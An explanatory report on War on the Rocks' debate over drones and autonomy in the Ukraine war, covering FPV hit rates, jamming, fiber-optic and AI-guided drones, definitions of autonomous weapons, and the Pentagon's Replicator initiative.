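# War on the Rocks on drones and autonomy in Ukraine and the Replicator initiative

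## What is War on the Rocks, and how did its writers describe the drone war?

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes commentary and podcasts on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its contributors have disagreed about what cheap drones mean for armies. They have also disagreed about Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 plan to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within two years. Two of them have since changed positions they took in 2025.

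Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks, which went online on July 8, 2013, according to the site's *Top 25 from our first year*. Evans had worked at think tanks in Washington and London and, according to the biography on the site's *Ryan Evans* page, in Afghanistan as a civilian with the US Army. The contributors include former diplomats, officers and sergeants as well as scholars of war. According to the site's *About* page, "We do not impose conclusions on our authors or our readers." Articles therefore reflect their writers' own judgment, and serving officers usually add that they do not speak for their service.

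War on the Rocks' editors reject about 95 percent of pitches and submissions, according to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. They want authors with personal experience of the subject, which mostly means military service, a government career or a record of peer-reviewed publication. Their intended readers range from "grunts to admirals" and include cabinet secretaries, civil servants and graduate students. They welcome rebuttals but don't publish news reporting. They tell authors to open with something provocative, put the thesis in the first two paragraphs and finish with a prescription, normally within 2,500 words. That format favors bold claims, which is one reason to look at each article's evidence as well as its headline.

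### The drones over Ukraine

Stacie Pettyjohn's War on the Rocks article, *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), described which drones the two armies were flying and how they used them. Pettyjohn directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the article draws on her longer CNAS study, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024).

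The drone many people pictured first was the Bayraktar TB2, a large, reusable Turkish aircraft that dropped guided bombs on Russian troops advancing on Kyiv in early 2022. After Russia relaxed its rules for firing surface-to-air missiles, Russian crews shot down most of the TB2s, and smaller drones replaced them.

Some of these drones are used only for surveillance. Military reconnaissance drones, such as Ukraine's Furia and Russia's Orlan-10, have good sensors, fly far and stay up for a long time, and they usually belong to battalions or larger units. Commercial quadcopters, which are camera drones with four rotors, cost a few thousand dollars and have shorter range and less battery life. Both armies had quadcopters at every level by early 2024, and Pettyjohn wrote that no unit on either side would attack without at least one overhead.

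Other drones are used for one-way attacks. The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera and usually flies it only once, into the target. Ukrainians first built these weapons from racing drones. They measure seven to 12 inches on each side and carry a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, according to Jakub Jajcay's *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). Loitering munitions, such as the Russian Lancet and the Switchblade that Ukraine uses, are purpose-built one-way attack drones that can wait over an area before they strike. They cost more than FPV drones, and by early 2024 they had become the preferred weapon against enemy guns and radars.

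Russia sends Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, against targets across Ukraine, partly to draw fire from air defenses before more expensive missiles arrive and partly to locate those defenses. Ukraine builds its own long-range drones to strike deep inside Russia, which it had no other way to do in early 2024.

Defense writers call a weapon *attritable* if it is cheap enough for its owner to accept losing many. The opposite, in Pentagon shorthand, is an *exquisite* system, which is highly capable, expensive and bought in small numbers, like a stealth fighter. The CNAS study argues that drones are no harder to shoot down than crewed aircraft, but that an army can accept losing them if it can replace them quickly. Both sides applied the same reasoning to *electronic warfare*, the use of the radio spectrum against an enemy, which here mostly means jamming the signals that control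 a drone, carry its video or help it navigate. Jamming was the most effective defense against drones at the time, but protecting commercial drones from it would have raised their price considerably, so both armies bought more of the cheap ones instead.

### How drones worked with artillery

According to Pettyjohn, artillery was still the dominant weapon of the war in early 2024, and drones mattered most for directing its fire. Crews often used several drones for one strike. A high-flying drone spotted a possible target, and its crew then sent in a smaller, cheaper drone to confirm that the target was an enemy formation worth shelling. A third drone provided a position exact enough for the howitzers to fire on. That drone, or another small one, then checked the result, and if the target had survived, the drone's crew helped the gunners correct their aim.

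Pettyjohn calls such a group a stack. Its pilots coordinated by text chat, cell phone or battle-management software, whereas in a swarm the drones would coordinate with one another. Because several aircraft shared the jobs, losing one did not necessarily break the chain. When somebody watched where shells fell, accuracy improved so much that an ordinary unguided shell could do roughly the work of a precision weapon.

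Reconnaissance drones also found enemy guns for loitering munitions to destroy. Against tanks, a surveillance drone located the vehicle and guided the FPV pilot to it before the FPV drone's battery ran out. A single FPV hit typically stopped a tank without destroying it. Artillery or more FPV drones then finished it off, aiming at weak points such as the rear of the turret.

With so many cameras overhead, neither army could easily gather troops, surprise the other or attack. Soldiers spread out, hid and advanced on foot, since vehicles near the front drew fire. Pettyjohn concluded that drones had given the defense the advantage, but that an attacker could still make progress when conditions kept drones out of the air.

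### Evolution or revolution?

Pettyjohn argued that all this did not amount to a revolution, using a demanding definition from the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich. For Krepinevich, a revolution in military affairs fundamentally changes the character and conduct of a conflict by dramatically raising the combat power of armed forces, "often an order of magnitude or greater", and makes old weapons, ways of fighting and kinds of organization obsolete. Besides adopting new technology, armies must find new concepts for using it and change their structure and culture to match.

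Pettyjohn's evidence was partly about firepower. In early 2024 an FPV drone cost about $400, a fraction of the price of other weapons. But it carried about three pounds of explosive, while the basic American 155mm shell contains almost 24. It therefore took eight drones, costing $3,200, to deliver as much explosive as one shell. Each drone also needed a skilled pilot, and jamming limited how many could attack together, whereas howitzers can fire rapid salvos or keep up slower fire for as long as the ammunition lasts. The comparison understates the drone's effectiveness a little, since three pounds of explosive flown into an open hatch can do more damage than 24 pounds that land in the next field. But it supports Pettyjohn's narrower claim that FPV drones could supplement howitzers but not replace them.

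Pettyjohn also pointed out that neither side kept an advantage for long. Ukraine pioneered the FPV attack drone, Russia copied it and used it against Ukraine's counteroffensive in summer 2023, and by early 2024 Russia was making more of them than Ukraine. Drones had not given either side control of the air. She granted that the argument was in many ways academic, because drones were "profoundly changing warfare at a tactical level" whatever one called it. She thought a real revolution could still come if drones became more autonomous and armies connected them more widely with other weapons.

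Fourteen months later, two American military teachers took the other side on the same site. Antonio Salinas is a serving Army officer, and Jason LeVay teaches joint doctrine at the Army's Command and General Staff College. In *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, Salinas and LeVay (2025) compared the FPV drone to the arquebus, an early musket that was slow and unreliable on its own. The Spanish *tercio* of the 16th century combined arquebusiers with blocks of pikemen and dominated European battlefields for nearly a century. The *tercio* also required standing armies, new doctrine and new taxes to pay for them. Salinas and LeVay thought FPV drones would force a similar reorganization. They proposed starting with an infantry platoon in which a nine-man drone squad replaces one of the three rifle squads.

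They argued that FPV drones are more than cheap artillery. Guns fire at coordinates, they wrote, while a drone pilot can follow a man through a window or along a trench, so cover and concealment no longer protect soldiers as they once did. Their statistics are less reliable. They attributed 60 to 70 percent of *casualties* in Ukraine to drones, but later gave the same range for damaged and destroyed Russian *systems*. Jajcay thought the casualty figure was probably about right but noted that it covers all drones, not just FPVs.

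Jajcay is a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team and came away disillusioned. Six weeks after Salinas and LeVay wrote, he complained, almost certainly about them, that "experienced military officers writing in these pages" expected a revolution like the one muskets had brought.

In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) changed their minds. They drew on the historian Jeremy Black's idea that cavalry dominated medieval Europe because infantry had declined after the collapse of the Roman institutions that trained and paid for disciplined foot soldiers. They argued that drones flourish in Ukraine for a comparable reason. Russia failed to win control of the air or to coordinate its infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft in a moving battle, so the front froze, which suits people who fly drones from fixed positions. In their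 view, an army that could move fast would overrun the operators or drive them off, and drones would become "deadly nuisances".

Salinas and LeVay retracted their earlier thesis with unusual openness. Salinas had been reading 2,500 years of military history for his doctoral exams, and this, rather than anything in the war itself, persuaded him that institutions and training matter more than weapons. The new argument rests on a case in which large forces, with drones on both sides, meet on the move before either can dig in. Nobody has yet observed this, as the two partly concede. The argument also blames the stalemate almost entirely on Russian failings, though Russian FPV drones had also helped to contest a Ukrainian offensive. Salinas and LeVay allowed that they might be judging Russia too much by Western ideas of how an army should fight.

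Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defense minister, made the case for a revolution after they had abandoned it. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, his paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, bases that case on "affordable precise mass". He starts with the precision weapons of the 1990s, which let Western armies substitute accuracy for numbers but were so expensive that forces and stockpiles shrank. Cheap drones offer both accuracy and numbers. A defender may then spend far more on stopping an attack than the attacker spent on launching it, as happened when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Drones have also divided the sky into layers, so an air force may control the higher altitudes and still have no effective defense against small drones a few hundred feet up.

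Zagorodnyuk agrees with the skeptics that Ukraine still needs artillery and armor, but he thinks this proves little, since earlier revolutions in military affairs did not make every other weapon redundant either. His real disagreement with Pettyjohn is over what counts as a revolution. Ukraine has not had one if a revolution must make the howitzer obsolete, but his case is much stronger if it only has to change the mix of weapons that wins battles and the way armies organize to use them.

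Some of that reorganization has happened. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on 38 interviews, describes drone companies inside Ukrainian brigades, new military specialties for drone crews and a separate branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems. In 2024, Pettyjohn called the plan for that branch a possible "harbinger of a revolution", but worried that it might separate drones from the weapons they worked best with. Molloy cites an assessment that small drones now cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, a large change from early 2024, when drones mainly spotted targets for artillery.

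Erik Davis (2025) makes an American version of the argument, focusing on numbers, in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College. He contends that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that challenges the old principle of concentrating one's forces. He expects production to keep accelerating, partly because of Jevons's paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

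### How far the numbers have grown

Ukrainian drone production has accelerated so far. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and an average of more than 200,000 in 2025.

Ukrainian drones flew more than 449,000 missions in July 2026, 3 percent more than in June, according to General Staff figures in UNN's *Силы обороны выполнили более 449 тысяч задач с помощью БПЛА в июле* (2026). The number of missions differs from the number of drones used up, since a reconnaissance drone can fly many missions and an FPV drone normally flies one. Totals also depend heavily on who is counting and how. Ukrainian troops logged over 1.8 million completed missions for September in the Mission Control system, according to Ukrinform's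 *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026). Drone use did not quadruple in two months, so the two systems are presumably counting different things.

Russia's drone numbers have grown too. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 809 Lancets, more than 7,000 Shaheds and similar attack or decoy drones, and over 43,000 small tactical drones that month. These counts exclude the drones that Ukraine didn't stop. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Zoriana Katola, 2026) gives that total for a single day around the start of December, and reports that Russia used more than 10,000 on one day in October.

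## How well do cheap drones work, and what have jamming and autonomy changed?

War on the Rocks' most detailed figures on how often drones hit their targets come from Jajcay, who kept statistics on his FPV team's missions in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025.

In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit its intended target and the warhead exploded. In roughly another 10 percent, the drone hit its target but the warhead didn't explode. The 43 percent figure leaves out missions that headquarters requested but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or jamming. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent.

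Enemy jamming downed the drone in 31 percent of sorties. The team lost about 3 percent to Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned it about, and at least 3 percent to interference from other drones, because as many as a dozen teams might be competing for a handful of radio frequencies. If these categories don't overlap, about 10 percent of sorties failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries and pilots flying into trees or power lines. A quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, few had cameras that worked in the dark, and wind, rain, snow and fog stopped flights.

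Jajcay thought 43 percent was "not bad". He was more troubled by the choice of targets. The vast majority of sorties were against targets already hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone. Fewer than one in ten did what he thought only an FPV drone could do, which was to strike precisely at a target that no other weapon could reach. He attributed this partly to commanders, who had the drones available and didn't pay for them, and so used them for jobs that cheaper weapons could do.

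All this comes from one team in one sector. Jajcay did not publish the number of sorties, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the results. A 43 percent success rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 sorties and about five with 400. Jajcay also wrote that his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, so a unit with more cautious commanders might have lost fewer drones.

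### What does a hit cost?

Each sortie used up about $500 of equipment, so at a 43 percent success rate, a hit cost about $1,160. Declined missions don't affect this figure because they used up no drones. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so even at $100 a shell, a mortar is cheaper if it needs fewer than about 12 shells per hit.

Jajcay did not say how many shells a mortar needs, and the comparison covers only ammunition, leaving out the crews, their training and the risks they run. He reported that a well-trained mortar crew can land rounds on a target in less than five minutes, while his drone team took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions. He could not remember hitting anything beyond the range of mortars.

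Jamming downed 31 percent of the sorties. If those had succeeded as often as the rest, the success rate would have been 43 out of 69, or about 62 percent, and a hit would have cost about $800. A mortar crew would have to hit the target within eight shells to match that cost. The true success rate without jamming may be lower, since troops probably put their jammers near whatever they most want to protect, and such targets may be harder to hit for other reasons too. Jajcay's complaint about already-struck targets would also still apply, because a drone that gets through adds little if a mortar hit the same target ten minutes earlier.

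Official figures suggest that drones have since replaced other weapons for many strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said in September 2026 that drones made more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). If that is even roughly right, mortars can no longer be hitting most targets before drones do. But the figure includes munitions dropped from reusable drones, which Jajcay considered a cheaper alternative to FPVs. It also doesn't show whether another weapon would have done the same job for less money.

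### Fiber-optic drones

Jamming either the control signal or the video usually stops an FPV attack. When Russian jammers were on, Jajcay found FPV operations "effectively impossible", although the Russians couldn't fly their own drones at the same time.

One way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio with a fiber-optic cable, which trails behind the drone and carries the commands and video. Pilots then don't have to wait for a free frequency, and the drone saves the battery power that a radio transmitter would use. It can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass.

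Russia was the first to use these drones at scale, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Effective Ukrainian jamming helped push Russian developers toward cable, and then toward mesh radio, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Russia depends on Chinese imports for both.

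The cable can snag, and it may tangle if the pilot circles a target or doubles back. Several operators told Jajcay they resisted using such drones for these reasons. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, said in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* that the spool makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, so it is easier to shoot down. Defenders therefore went back to physical methods. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists shotguns and barriers among them, along with radar and acoustic sensors to give warning.

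Price and supply have been harder to predict. In 2025 Jajcay estimated that a fiber-optic drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled model, and expected the price to fall. Instead, Chinese suppliers raised the price of fiber from about $4–5 per kilometer to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. At those prices, 20 kilometers of cable costs $400 to $600, about as much as a whole radio-controlled FPV drone. Drone makers were competing for fiber with AI data center builders. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* (2026) reported that one Ukrainian manufacturer had seen a tenfold increase.

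Ukraine nevertheless kept buying fiber-optic drones. Its military received 374,000 through central contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92 percent as many again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. The 2025 deliveries equal about 8 percent of the 4.5 million FPV drones a year that Molloy says Ukraine was making, though units also bought fiber-optic drones themselves. That is consistent with a Ukrainian analyst's January estimate, reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), that fiber-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. Soldiers told the same reporter that they received too few and that many were defective.

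Reports since then differ on whether the use of fiber-optic drones is growing. A soldier in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in May that the price of a 50-kilometer spool of fiber had risen from $300 to "easily $2,500" and that troops were using fiber-optic drones less than before, according to DroneXL (2026). *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that by September they made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure may not hold across the whole front. In November, an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that Russian forces were using more fiber-optic Molniya drones in several areas, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

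### Terminal guidance

The other way to counter jamming is to keep the radio but make the drone less dependent on it. When Pettyjohn judged drones evolutionary in March 2024, people were remotely piloting the vast majority of them, usually with one operator steering and another handling navigation and communications. Software did smaller jobs, such as automatic takeoff and landing. Ukrainian developers were working on *terminal guidance*, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. Pettyjohn predicted that this would be a "notable breakthrough", because it could defeat jamming and might reduce the skill needed to fly FPV drones. Javelin anti-tank missiles already guided themselves to a target picked by a soldier, but doing this cheaply would be new.

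By autumn 2025, terminal guidance was fairly standard in Ukrainian FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. The article compares the simpler versions to the focus tracking in a digital camera and expresses doubt that they amount to a technological revolution.

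Apart from jamming, Jajcay described how hills and buildings often blocked the radio signal as a drone came down toward its target. His pilots sometimes coped by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there, which made it hard to hit something as small as a doorway. Even simple terminal guidance software could help by steering the drone during those last seconds. But the pilot still has to find and select the target first, so a jammer that breaks the link early enough can still prevent the attack.

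The journalist David Axe thinks the software has largely solved Jajcay's main problem. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) replied that Jajcay had been right to be disillusioned but that times had changed. According to Axe, Ukraine adopted terminal guidance on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025 and for "middle strike" drones in 2026. Middle strike drones are fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes well behind the front. They began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, and Axe thinks they may prove decisive.

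Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, who all previously worked on defense policy at the Pentagon, also report in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (2026) that strikes on Russian logistics 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front have become more effective. They attribute Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 largely to drones. An analyst at RUSI, a London defense think tank, gives more credit for Ukraine's improved position to better coordination of drones with infantry and artillery in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*. If the RUSI analyst is right, progress at the front is poor evidence of how well any one piece of software works.

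The growth of fiber-optic drones is a reason to doubt that terminal guidance has "largely solved" jamming. The National Guard would have had less reason to move most of its fleet to an expensive, awkward cable if a cheap software module did the same job. This isn't conclusive, because fiber also provides a clear picture and lets drones lie in wait. But it suggests that commanders still don't trust software to replace the link between pilot and drone.

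Manufacturers' figures are more dramatic. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using its products had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. If that were true everywhere, each hit would cost about $710 at $570 per sortie with the module, compared with $2,500 at $500 per sortie without it. But these were preliminary results from one customer, reported by the seller. In the same article, Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

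Some users were less impressed with the guidance. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it worked poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI committee until 2023 and now runs a company that makes autonomous systems, said in the same article that fiber optics had proved "far more effective" than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. Both spoke in September 2025, before the convoy attacks that Axe describes, and the software may well have improved since.

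Russia also struggled with autonomous targeting. Its Lancet loitering munition was supposed to recognize targets by itself, but Pettyjohn wrote in 2024 that the manufacturer had exaggerated what it could do. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, reviewed combat footage. The footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show them going after camouflaged targets. ISW suggested that Russia had developed fiber-optic drones at the same time so that it wouldn't have to wait for machine vision to mature. That was probably sensible, given how long Ukraine's software took to become useful.

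### Do people still choose the targets?

Terminal guidance does not make a drone fully autonomous in the usual sense. Pettyjohn uses the definition of Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons. Scharre reserves the term for weapons that search for targets, decide to engage them and attack, all "on their own". With terminal guidance, a person finds the target and decides to attack it, but can no longer call off the attack after the link breaks.

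The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* sets out a common scale of human control. With a human "in the loop", a weapon attacks only after a person authorizes it. With a human "on the loop", it can attack without authorization, but a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody authorizes or supervises the attack. The article finds that practice in Ukraine falls along a continuum rather than neatly into these categories. For example, when a drone finishes its attack without a radio link, a person has authorized the strike but can't supervise its last seconds.

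Pettyjohn found "few if any" fully autonomous drones in Ukraine in 2024 but thought that could change within a year or two. She mentioned a report that one Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, had already carried out a fully autonomous attack. She pointed out that such reports are hard to check, because a drone hitting a vehicle looks the same whether a person or software chose the target.

The breakthrough she expected in guidance came, but independent reports through mid-2026 still describe people choosing the targets. Horowitz and colleagues cite Ukraine's TFL-1 system, which can finish an attack without a data link after a human has picked the target. In the same month, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in the Norwegian technical press that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while software recognized objects and steered only the last part of the flight.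 In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used "task-level autonomy" to mean separate functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

Software has also begun to help with the search. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the pilot might not even see a target that the AI had spotted a kilometer away and marked with a small square. The title of Martyshchenko's report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". That goes further than the soldier, who described software finding and marking a target but didn't say who decides to attack it. Even if the pilot decides, his choice means less if he is confirming a target he can't make out himself.

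The obstacles to greater autonomy are partly technical. A small drone can carry only a modest computer, and it needs autonomy most when it can't reach a larger computer elsewhere. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Azhnyuk, who wants full autonomy and would profit from it, said that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was still far off.

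In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, published in War on the Rocks, Goncharuk (2025) argues for continuing to pursue autonomy. He defines "true AI autonomy" as the ability to carry out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data, including satellite navigation. Scharre's definition covers different systems. A robot that drives a wounded soldier to safety by itself would meet Goncharuk's definition, but it is not an autonomous weapon. Scharre would call a drone that chooses its own targets fully autonomous even if it navigates by satellite, but Goncharuk would not.

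Goncharuk mainly argues that jamming will keep cutting the link between people and machines. He adds that pilots are scarce, because training one to a basic level takes at least three months, and that a remotely controlled evacuation vehicle can strand a wounded soldier if it loses its signal. These are good reasons to want more autonomy, though they apply more easily to driving and navigation than to choosing whom to kill. His claim that Russia and China are already building machines that need no instructions has much less support, at least for Russia, whose difficulties ISW had described six months earlier. His company sells the kind of technology he recommends.

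Goncharuk (2026) took the argument further in May in *Cheap Missiles, Not Drones, Will Win the Next Air War*. Russia had begun fitting jet engines to its Shaheds, which he said could now reach about 460 miles per hour, compared with 280 for Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptor drones. He called the new Shaheds two to three times faster than the old ones, but by his own figures they are about five times faster. He proposed cheap missiles that find their own targets without satellites or a remote operator, though he admitted that no such missile yet exists at the price he wants. According to The Strategist, Ukraine has meanwhile developed faster interceptors with terminal guidance, so it is not limited to the propeller-driven models he criticizes.

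CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on the drone, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. By that standard, an army could hand much of the decision to kill to software even while people still flew every drone.

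## What was Replicator meant to do, and did it succeed?

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in a speech on August 28, 2023. She wanted the Pentagon to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in several domains, including air and sea. Ukraine's success with cheap drones partly inspired the initiative, but Hicks was thinking mainly of China's advantage in numbers, which she summed up as "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

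According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the reasoning was that an enemy can cripple a force that depends on a few expensive ships and aircraft, but would find one spread over many cheap machines harder to target. The enemy may also have to spend more on shooting the machines down than they cost. Officials said the new systems would supplement expensive, advanced ones rather than replace them.

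Hicks also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Defense officials call the gap between a working prototype and funded production the *valley of death*, because many projects end there. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman published in June 2026, describes several such valleys, including one between basic research and advanced development. Replicator focused on the gap between prototype and mass production. If the Pentagon could get drones into mass production quickly, officials could repeat the process with other weapons. Sherman, who was Hicks's speechwriter, favored the name Replicator because it reminded him of the machines in *Star Trek* that make objects on demand.

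### How the Pentagon chose and paid for the systems

The military services proposed and bought the drones, and Hicks did not create a new office for the purchases. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, coordinated the work. Every quarter, Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met with the other leaders involved to clear obstacles.

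Officials saved time mainly by doing several steps at once. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a real need, and choosing systems this way can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials settled this together on a secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech.

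Replicator was to cost about $1 billion, split roughly equally over two years. Hicks and Sherman quote a description of this as about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, but this must be a mistake, because $500 million a year is about 0.06 percent of a budget of more than $800 billion.

The Pentagon struggled to get even this modest sum on time. Hicks had launched the plan between budgets, so the Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other accounts. Congress instead put money into the 2024 defense budget, which it passed six months late. The law mentions "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman say the true figure was higher. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget for that year and largely froze spending at existing levels.

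Pentagon officials kept most of the list of systems secret, partly to hide it from China. They have confirmed that it includes uncrewed boats, two loitering munitions (AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600) and two reconnaissance drones (Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100). Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle, is reportedly on the list too. Hicks approved a second group of systems in summer 2024, with more emphasis on software that lets different machines communicate and work together. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

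In a September 2024 memo, Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved its resources to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, in August 2025. The task force did not announce the first Replicator 2 purchase until January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's memo, even though the program was meant to move quickly.

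### How autonomous were the systems?

The Pentagon called the first group "all-domain attritable autonomous" systems, but officials have revealed little about what each one can do without a human operator. They have mostly described coordination software, such as programs that let boats communicate and move as a swarm. Boats with this software can keep formation on their own while humans still make every decision to fire.

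Replicator's weapons had to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the original November 2012 version defines autonomous weapons much as Scharre does, so the term does not cover a loitering munition whose operator picks the target.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the January 2023 revision. Any part of the Pentagon that wants to develop such a weapon must put it through a demanding review by senior officials, unless an exemption applies. Commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, a rule the revision kept, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons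 System Directive* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide people through the review but no major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was partly meant to encourage project managers to go ahead.

A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any weapon in Replicator needed such a review.

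The 2023 rules applied throughout Replicator's two years, but they may no longer be current. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the memorandum allowed 90 days and aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat, warned against cutting tests or weakening human judgment over the use of force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The 90 days ended on September 3, but some of the 2023 testing rules could survive because a defense bill would write them into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

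### Was Replicator a gamble?

Three weeks after Hicks's speech, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called Replicator a "high-risk, high-reward gamble" in *Scaling the Future*, published in War on the Rocks (Kahn, 2023). She thought that the technology was ready and had shown its value in Ukraine, but that American industry was not set up to mass-produce cheap weapons. The budget process was also so slow that technology could be out of date before the money arrived. The military services sometimes resisted machines that required new ways of fighting, and the offices that built prototypes often had little contact with those that bought weapons. She gave the example of Task Force 59, a Navy unit that had used autonomous vessels successfully in the Persian Gulf but ordered only a fraction of what its suppliers could deliver.

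Kahn recommended that the Pentagon seek an early win by picking one system that was ready for mass production, funding it and announcing it, so that companies and skeptical officials would take the rest of Replicator seriously. The Pentagon did roughly that with the Switchblade 600. In *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion at Brookings, a Washington think tank, former DIU deputy director Aditi Kumar cited the Switchblade as a weapon that was ready to scale. Ukraine was already using it, but Kumar recalled that the company was still producing it only in single-digit quantities.

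The announcement came only in May 2024, eight months after Kahn's article. Before naming anything, officials had to write a guide to what was secret, and they discovered that nobody had given DIU the authority to classify information. This is a good example of the bureaucratic problems that worried Kahn.

Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University and calls himself a swarming addict, rejected the "gamble" label a month later on the same site, in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023). He considered swarming "a proven form of warfare" with a long history. One of his examples was Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea, where decoys, drone boats and missiles used together had made Russia consider withdrawing warships from Crimea.

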